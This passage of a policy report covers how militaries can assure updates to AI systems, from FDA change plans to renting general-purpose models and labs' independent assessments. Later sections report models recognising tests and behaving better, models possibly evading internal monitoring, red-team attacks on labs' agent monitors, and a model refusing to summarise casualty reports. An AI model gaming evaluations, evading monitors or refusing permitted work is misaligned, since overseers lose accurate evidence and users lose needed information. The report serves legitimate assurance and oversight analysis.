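The protocol is the most demanding part. The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. Otherwise, a detector could get 5 percent worse at each of 20 updates and pass every comparison with its predecessor, although its miss rate would have grown by a factor of

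1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7.

The manufacturer must also commit in advance to dropping any change that fails its tests. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty test rig. The army should leave that judgment to its independent testers, because a supplier whose change has just failed has an incentive to blame the test.

A manufacturer must follow its authorized plan, even though FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or go to court. The current edition of the guidance, dated August 2025 (FDA, 2025), sets out what a plan must include and which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

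### What falls outside the plan

A plan cannot change what a device is for. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

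Software that examines skin lesions can move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a heat-sensing camera. The manufacturer also can't offer it directly to patients, because the plan did not cover the risks of use without a clinician.

The third example is stricter. A manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but can't use the plan's method to establish the correct answers for its test data. Using a different method is enough on its own to require a new application. Likewise, if the army's plan called for two people to label each image and a third to settle disagreements, a supplier that used one labeler would need new approval.

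The main weakness of these plans is that they cover only changes someone foresaw. An enemy's decoys, for example, may be harder to foresee than new uniforms. A manufacturer could try to cover everything with a vague plan, so FDA recommends that plans contain a small number of specific changes. If FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve problems with a plan, FDA can authorize the device without it.

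### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve is AI software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorized a change plan along with the original device, and the developer has since updated the software under that plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

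The developer also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one in each subgroup of patients, meaning that it performed no worse by more than a preset margin. This protects a subgroup from a large drop in performance that the overall figures would hide. It doesn't protect individual patients, since the new version could fix ten diagnostic errors in a subgroup, make ten new ones and still pass.

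The change plan for Natural Cycles, an app that uses body temperature to estimate when a woman is fertile, shows how precise the pass marks can be. In 2024 the app's maker sought clearance for the plan alone, which would let the app accept readings from new wearable devices. With each new device, the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of cycles in which the app detects ovulation must be at least 85.5 percent, according to Innolitics. A small trial with a lucky result would therefore fail. The army should write its limits the same way, since a system with no misses in 500 encounters could still have a miss rate of one in 170.

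### Substantial modification under EU law

The EU AI Act has a similar effect through different rules. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs another after a "substantial modification", a change that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the supplier defined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

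*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that advance description must be, so one supplier might write "periodic retraining" while another might list datasets and pass marks. EU medical device law has no direct equivalent to this concept, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the device law.

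A hospital that buys a device before regulators settle this question should ask for the supplier's list of planned changes and attach it to the contract. The hospital can then refuse an update that is not on the list, whatever the regulators decide.

### Security authorization is not safety approval

The US military already has a way to approve frequent software releases, but it was designed to address security. Before a system can run on a military network, an official must accept its cyber risk. Under continuous authorization, the official approves a team's process for building, checking and monitoring software, and the team can then release new versions without a separate decision on each. Lugo and Davis describe this as one way the software pathway is meant to keep programs responsive to changing needs.

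The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recognizes that AI systems may keep changing in operation, such as through new training data or additional models. All AI systems still need a security assessment and authorization. The guide states that it does not set performance expectations for AI and refers readers elsewhere for those.

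A retrained detector could therefore come from the right supplier, contain no malicious code, pass every security check and still miss one person in 50. An automated release process could install it on all 40 trucks overnight. The army should add a step that holds each release until the person responsible for safety approves it.

Security and safety can also conflict. A patch for the truck's radio may be urgent, and waiting weeks for track tests would leave the truck open to attack. But the patch could slow the computer and delay braking. A timing check on a truck's own computer takes about an hour, a reasonable delay even for an urgent patch.

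### Learning in operation

With the fourth option, the detector would adapt to dust or a new uniform as soon as either appeared. The FDA will consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. It also asks manufacturers to discuss such devices with it early, because they are more complex to review. Aviation regulators are starting with models that stay fixed in service.

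The first difficulty is that the truck has no reliable way to label new training data. About 98 percent of scanner stops are for things such as tall grass, so if the detector learned to treat every stop as a person it had missed, nearly all of those labels would be wrong. An enemy could also stage encounters to train the truck to behave incorrectly.

The second difficulty is testing. If each truck learns separately, testing all 40 detectors once would take

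40 × 2,995 = 119,800

encounters, about as many as the fleet has in three years, and the detectors would have changed again before testers finished. The scanner would still limit the harm, but its catch rate would keep changing too.

Learning is easier to control if the truck can adjust only one setting. Suppose the detector reports a person when its score exceeds a threshold, and the truck may move that threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 to suit the light. Lowering the threshold can only add reports. Testers can therefore check the miss rate at 0.5, where it is highest, and the false stops at 0.3, where they are most frequent. If the detector passes both tests, every setting in between is acceptable. Testers have no such shortcut if the truck can adjust millions of weights.

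### How a better average hides new failures

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The Waymo update that led cars to drive past stopped school buses is an example, but one incident does not show how often updates cause regressions. The army has to measure that rate for its own detector by running both versions on the same recordings.

Suppose it does this with 10,000 recorded encounters. The old detector misses ten people and the new one misses eight, which looks like a 20 percent improvement. The encounters divide as follows:

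| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds the person** | 9,984 | 6 |
| **Old version misses the person** | 8 | 2 |

Six of the new version's eight misses are people whom the old one saw. To judge whether the new version is really better, testers use only the 14 encounters on which the versions disagree. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to six is

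*p* = 2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + … + C(14,6)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × 6,476 / 16,384 ≈ 0.79,

where C(14,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* encounters out of 14. Equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about four times in five, so the recordings do not show an improvement. With eight misses corrected, the new version could have introduced at most one and still passed the usual 5 percent test.

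More recordings would help only slowly. If the versions really differ in the ratio of eight to six, testers need about 380 disagreements for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 14 disagreements per 10,000 encounters, that takes about 273,000 encounters, or nearly seven years of driving by the whole fleet. Requiring proof of improvement would block most modest updates. A more practical rule would require the new version to meet the contract's limits and not be worse than the old one by more than a set margin, overall or in any listed condition.

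Someone should also look at the six new misses, because which people they are matters more than the total. Suppose all ten people the old version missed were standing, and the six new misses are people lying down. The truck hits one in 20 of the standing people it misses but half of those lying down. Without the scanner, the expected number of people hit per 10,000 encounters goes from

10 × 1/20 = 0.5 to 2 × 1/20 + 6 × 1/2 = 3.1.

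The new version detects more people than the old one but hits six times as many. Only about 20 of the 10,000 people would be lying down, so the problem would not show up in the overall average, but checking each condition separately would reveal it at once.

### Reusing the same test

The army needs to test both versions on the same recordings to compare them, but each time it reuses the recordings, they become a poorer measure of performance on the road. Suppose it tells the supplier which ten people the old detector missed. The supplier trains on similar images, and the next version finds all ten, but on new encounters the same training fixes only two misses in every ten. Having no misses in 10,000 stored encounters would normally mean a miss rate of at most three in 10,000, but the new version's true rate is eight in 10,000.

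Keeping the images secret does not fully solve this, because the supplier can also learn from repeated attempts. Say it submits 20 versions that each miss exactly one person in 1,000, and the army reports only whether each passed. Each version has a 5 percent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

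Using new encounters for every attempt would stop the supplier from tuning to the test, but an update could still pass by luck. To keep the total chance of that near 5 percent over 20 attempts, the army can allow only 0.25 percent per attempt, which roughly doubles the test to 5,989 encounters.

FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias, but does not prescribe a method. The army could keep two test sets. The first would hold past misses, near misses and scenes such as the kneeling soldier. Every new version would have to handle all of them, and the supplier could see them, but nobody would use the results to estimate a miss rate. The second would hold fresh encounters for that estimate, and testers would retire them after one use. Testers would also log every attempt, including failures.

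### What fresh encounters cost

If the supplier updates the detector every quarter and each version needs 2,995 fresh encounters, the army needs 11,980 a year and 179,700 over 15 years. These figures allow one attempt per version and assume independent encounters. After the earlier correction for dummies that share a run, five trucks need about a week on the track for each update. If a day on the track costs $20,000, the bill is

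4 × 7 × $20,000 = $560,000

a year. Repeating the full test of all eight conditions would take 28 days per update and cost about $2.2 million a year. The five trucks would be on the track for nearly a third of the year.

Recordings from the fleet are a cheaper source of encounters. The trucks encounter about 10,000 people a quarter, and the army can run the new version on the video without letting it control anything. Reviewers have to find the people themselves, because footage chosen by the old detector would leave out anyone it missed. The video shows about two people an hour, so finding 2,995 encounters means reviewing about 1,500 hours of it, and quarterly updates would keep three or four reviewers busy full-time.

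Track tests are still needed for detecting people lying down, because a quarter's driving includes only about 20 of them. The video was also recorded with the old detector in use. If the new detector had braked later, the truck would have been in a different place, and the video doesn't show what the camera would have seen from there.

These costs are a reason not to update on a fixed schedule. With the scanner fitted, a version that cut misses by a fifth would prevent about 0.024 strikes a year, and its one-week track test would cost $140,000. The dust sensor costs $200,000 and prevents 0.09 strikes a year. The army should retrain when an alarm or a known change gives it a reason to, and spend the savings on the dust sensor first.

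### A tiered procedure for the truck

The army can combine the four options by matching the evidence to the change:

| Type of change | Evidence before release | Who approves | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software around the detector**, such as a radio patch | Identical detector output on stored images; timing check on the truck's computer | Program office's chief engineer | Reinstall the previous software |
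| **A setting within its tested range** | Tests at both ends of the range | Chief engineer, once for the whole range | Return to the default |
| **Planned retraining**, with the same camera and operating envelope | 2,995 fresh encounters without a miss; limits met in each condition; comparison with the original and last versions; scanner's catch rate measured again | Program manager, if every result is inside the plan | Restore the last version on all trucks |
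| **Anything outside the plan**, such as a new camera or driving in snow | New hazard analysis, full track test and a trial with soldiers | Acquisition executive, with the user representative's agreement | Restore the old version, equipment and envelope |
| **Urgent fix after a collision** | All stored past failures handled; 150 independent encounters without a miss | Acquisition executive, for 30 days and at 15 kilometers an hour | Park the trucks or put drivers in them |
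| **Weights that change while driving** | None that the army could gather in time | Nobody | Not applicable |

The third row needs care because the truck's risk is High and only the acquisition executive can accept it. The executive's acceptance memo would have to include the plan and state that the acceptance covers any version within the plan's limits. If a result falls outside those limits, the decision goes back to the executive. The program manager then checks results against limits set by someone more senior, and should not be able to relax them to meet a schedule.

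The supplier may dispute which row a change belongs in. A useful default is to count any change to the weights as retraining, even if the supplier calls it a bug fix. Pruning the network and converting it to run on a new processor also count. The contract already bars new versions that the army has not approved, so the supplier has to declare each change before it reaches a truck.

The army should release an approved version to a few trucks first. Four trucks encounter about 330 people in a month of driving. If reviewers check every encounter and find no misses, they can rule out only miss rates above about one in 110. A staged release can catch a gross failure before it reaches the other 36 trucks, but it cannot replace the test.

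Each truck should store the previous version, and mechanics should practice restoring it, because an untested rollback may fail when the unit needs it. Soldiers also need to know which version is running. If a new version brakes earlier, drivers behind the truck have to leave more room, and they have to readjust after a rollback.

Restoring the previous version does not always make the system as safe as it used to be. If the army retrained the detector because it missed people in a new uniform, the previous version will still miss them. The approval for each update should therefore state whether the previous version is still fit to use. If it isn't, the fallback is a human driver.

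## When the supplier controls a general-purpose model

The army can refuse an update to the truck's detector because it holds a copy of the weights, wrote the requirements and keeps its own test images. It loses most of that control when it rents a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which is sold for many uses and usually runs on the supplier's computers. Public buyers can rarely build such a model. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites.

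Suppose the army rents an AI assistant for its truck convoy planners. It summarizes road reports, drafts orders and answers questions. The supplier never wrote a specification for those tasks and does not disclose the assistant's training data. The assistant can produce almost any text, and the supplier decides when to release a new version and retire the old one. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely is obsolete for models that do many tasks and change constantly.

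### How an office tool comes to matter for safety

The army bought the assistant for paperwork, so nobody analyzed its hazards. Then a planner asks it which route is quietest, and its summary leaves out a line in a road report about a new refugee camp. Along that route the trucks meet 50 people an hour instead of two. If ten trucks drive it for four hours a day over 30 days, they spend 1,200 hours there. With the scanner fitted, and allowing for dust, the expected number of people hit is

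1,200 × (0.12 / 20,000) × (50 / 2) = 0.18.

That is more than the 0.12 expected for the whole fleet in a normal year. The army's alarm for units that meet more than four people an hour would go off after a week, which would cut the figure to about 0.04. But the detector and scanner would have worked no worse than usual, so nobody investigating them would find the cause.

The US military has used a general-purpose model much closer to the use of force. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite a book on Maven for a later peak of 5,000 targets in a day.

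These figures count targets, not errors. They don't show how many targets people rejected, or how much of the work Claude did and how much Maven's other software did. They do give a sense of how little time a human check may get. If 20 analysts were on duty around the clock, they would have

24 × 60 × 20 / 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes

for each target, and less than six minutes at the later pace. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to the model. A commander could measure this by planting false targets in the queue and counting how many the analysts reject.

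The assistant only informs a person, so its software criticality index would probably be 3 for a mishap that could kill someone. The army should base the rating on what planners do with the assistant's answers, and revise it when planners start using them for something new.

### Which assurance steps still work

| Step | With the rented assistant | Why, or what replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Works | It starts from how planners use the answers |
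| Requirements | Work for a narrow task | Testers can check "list every camp, school and market in the road reports" but not "help planners" |
| Run-time limits | Work for some outputs | Simple software can reject a closed road but cannot tell what a summary left out |
| Checks on training data | Fail | The supplier does not disclose the data |
| Testing before use | Needs a substitute | The army writes its own test from its own records |
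| Assurance case | Needs a substitute | The argument rests on the army's tests and backups, not on how the supplier built the model |
| Monitoring | Works | The army can log questions and answers and review a sample |
| Approval of updates | Fails by default | The contract has to fix the version |

The army's own test is the most valuable item in the table, because only the army knows what its planners will ask. The Defense Department's test manual does not cover generative AI, so the program office has to design the test itself. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they were not written for road reports and the model may have been trained on their questions.

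Suppose the army allows the assistant to leave a crowded place out of at most one summary in 1,000. As with the detector, testers need 2,995 independent summaries without an omission to show with 95 percent confidence that the assistant meets this limit. If a specialist takes ten minutes to compare each summary with the original report, the test takes about 500 hours, or a month for three people. That would take all 30 days that the department's January 2026 strategy allows for deploying a new model.

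Testers cannot save much time by asking the same questions repeatedly. The assistant may word its answer differently each time, but it will tend to stumble over the same reports. If testers run 300 reports ten times each and the correlation between answers to the same report is 0.8, the 3,000 answers are worth only

3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 366

independent ones.

Keeping the test secret is also harder. The army could test the detector on its own computers, but it has to send each test question to wherever a rented model runs. The contract should bar the supplier from keeping the test or training on it, or the model should run on a network that the army controls. If neither is possible, the army needs fresh reports to test each version.

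A government laboratory could take on some of this work. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data make it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test. But the platform covers only selected areas, and a good grade in one of them would not show that the assistant detects refugee camps.

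### What suppliers publish about their own models

Suppliers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and the results of their safety tests. Some also publish longer documents about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument has eight main claims, two of them with subclaims, and a list of limitations, so it looks a lot like an assurance case.

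However, the report makes a case for a different claim from the army's. Most of it concerns what Anthropic's models might do inside the company, such as evading its monitoring, rather than whether a model summarizes a road report correctly. It also describes the models that existed on July 15, so a buyer who has to deploy a new model within 30 days may have to decide before any such report covers that model.

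A frank report can still tell a buyer something useful about the supplier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. A customer could hardly have discovered the gap alone, so a buyer should not count the supplier's filters as a control without some way to check that they are on.

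In December OpenAI described its own methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026). It uses fixed sets of tests, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behavior. The paper also explains each method's limits. Both companies face the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The truck's detector cannot do this, so testers of a general-purpose model have one more reason to use questions planners have actually asked.

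### METR's review of Anthropic's report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has checked several of Anthropic's reports. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

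They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers accepted the top claim but not much of the argument for it. Their reason for accepting it matters to a buyer as much as the verdict. Someone might similarly call a truck safe because its engine is too weak for it to go fast. That could be true, but only until a mechanic fits a bigger engine, and suppliers of general-purpose models often release more capable versions.

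Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

In March, METR (2026) similarly agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It doubted the alignment tests, partly because the model might detect that it was being tested, and knew of minor misbehavior the tests had missed. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A buyer who deploys a model soon after release has little such evidence.

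METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's February argument about AI that automates research, and found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

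### Assessors inside the laboratories

A buyer tests a finished model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage come too late for some risks. These tests cannot reveal what a model did inside the company before release, or whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack began much earlier in development.

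Both companies have since given outside assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported.

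OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, in which staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

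| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with the most access; SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate its models | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like for METR | An agreed scope for each organization |
| Publication | METR publishes without a veto; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
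| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

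Redactions can remove much of what a buyer would want to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to disclose that it had relied on evidence readers cannot see. A defense buyer has staff with security clearances and a contract to offer, so it can ask to read the full version.

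Outside researchers can find vulnerabilities when a supplier gives them access. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later attacked OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. When the OpenAI work began, the company's monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since extended it to those runs for its most capable models.

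The army could use these assessments to support a claim such as "the assistant will not deliberately mislead planners." They provide almost no evidence about ordinary mistakes, which are the more likely reason for the missing refugee camp. If the army can afford only one kind of evidence, it should pay for its own test.

### Restrictions on what the buyer may do

A supplier can also limit what its customers do with a model. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over the company's attempts to enforce such limits on Claude. Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Kane and Chaudhry report that after this dispute, the department cleared seven more companies for its most highly classified networks.

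The department has a strong argument about authority. Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that cannot see classified plans is badly placed to overrule them. Commanders also can't depend on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during an operation.

Anthropic argues that legality does not make a use safe or wise. The company knows a good deal about where its model is unreliable, and the law may permit a use that the model cannot perform safely. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the decision to hold to its limits among several that helped safety but hurt it commercially.

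The two restrictions raise different problems for a buyer. The restriction on surveillance is a matter for law and negotiation, because no test can settle whether a government should use AI that way. The restriction on autonomous weapons is partly a warning about reliability, like an engine maker's temperature limit. Even if the department wins the legal right to use the model in autonomous weapons, it would need its own evidence that the model works in them.

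Program offices should settle these matters before award. The contract should list the prohibited uses, bar the supplier from adding to that list during the contract term, and name who decides whether a use is prohibited. It should also require notice, for example six months, before the supplier cuts off access.

The supplier may enforce its rules through training as well as through the contract, by making the model refuse certain requests. A refusal can be a hazard. If the assistant refuses to summarize a road report that describes casualties, the planner may miss the most important report of the day. The army's test should include such reports and count each refusal as an omission.

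### Four ways to keep control

Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. The test results then apply to the model that planners use, at least until the supplier retires it. If the supplier supports each version for 12 months and the army takes four of those months to test and approve it, planners get eight months of use, and the army needs 23 approvals over the trucks' 15 years. The contract should require the supplier to announce each retirement early enough for the army to approve a replacement first. It should also cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, which the supplier could otherwise change without changing the version number.

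The army could **host an open-weight model**, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. No supplier could change or withdraw the copy on the army's own servers, and the army could test it without sending the questions to anyone. But published weights seldom come with the training data, so the army still could not check that data for gaps. It would also have to run and secure the model itself, accept that rented models may be more capable, and check that the license and the developer's country of origin are acceptable.

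**Keep a second supplier.** A second approved model protects the army if the first supplier goes out of business, raises its price or objects to a use. It does less to catch mistakes. If each model leaves out a camp in one report in 100 and they fail independently, both leave it out in one report in 10,000. If a fifth of the omissions come from confusing wording that defeats both models, the rate is

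1/100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/100) ≈ 1/480.

The army would also have to test both models at every update, because an untested spare is not ready to take over.

**The buyer can exclude the model from safety functions.** Planners could use the assistant for drafts and summaries, but they would choose routes using the original reports and a map of crowded places that a named person keeps up to date.

| Option | Protects against | Leaves open |
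|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Unannounced changes | Retirement; disputes over use |
| Local open-weight model | Changes, retirement and loss of access | Undisclosed training data; the army's own upkeep |
| Second supplier | Loss of one supplier | Mistakes that both models make |
| Exclusion | Harm from wrong answers, if people comply | Gradual return to unsafe uses |

For the convoy planners, exclusion adds a few minutes of work a day and is clearly the best choice. A fixed version is still worth having because it keeps the drafts consistent. Central Command would lose much more through exclusion, since it used the model for speed. If a buyer in that position keeps the model, it should fix the version, test it on past cases with known answers, and give analysts separate imagery and enough time to disagree.

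A written ban will not hold by itself, because asking the assistant is quicker than reading the reports. The army can check by reading a random 200 of the questions that planners ask each month. If 2 percent of all questions are about which route to take, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.
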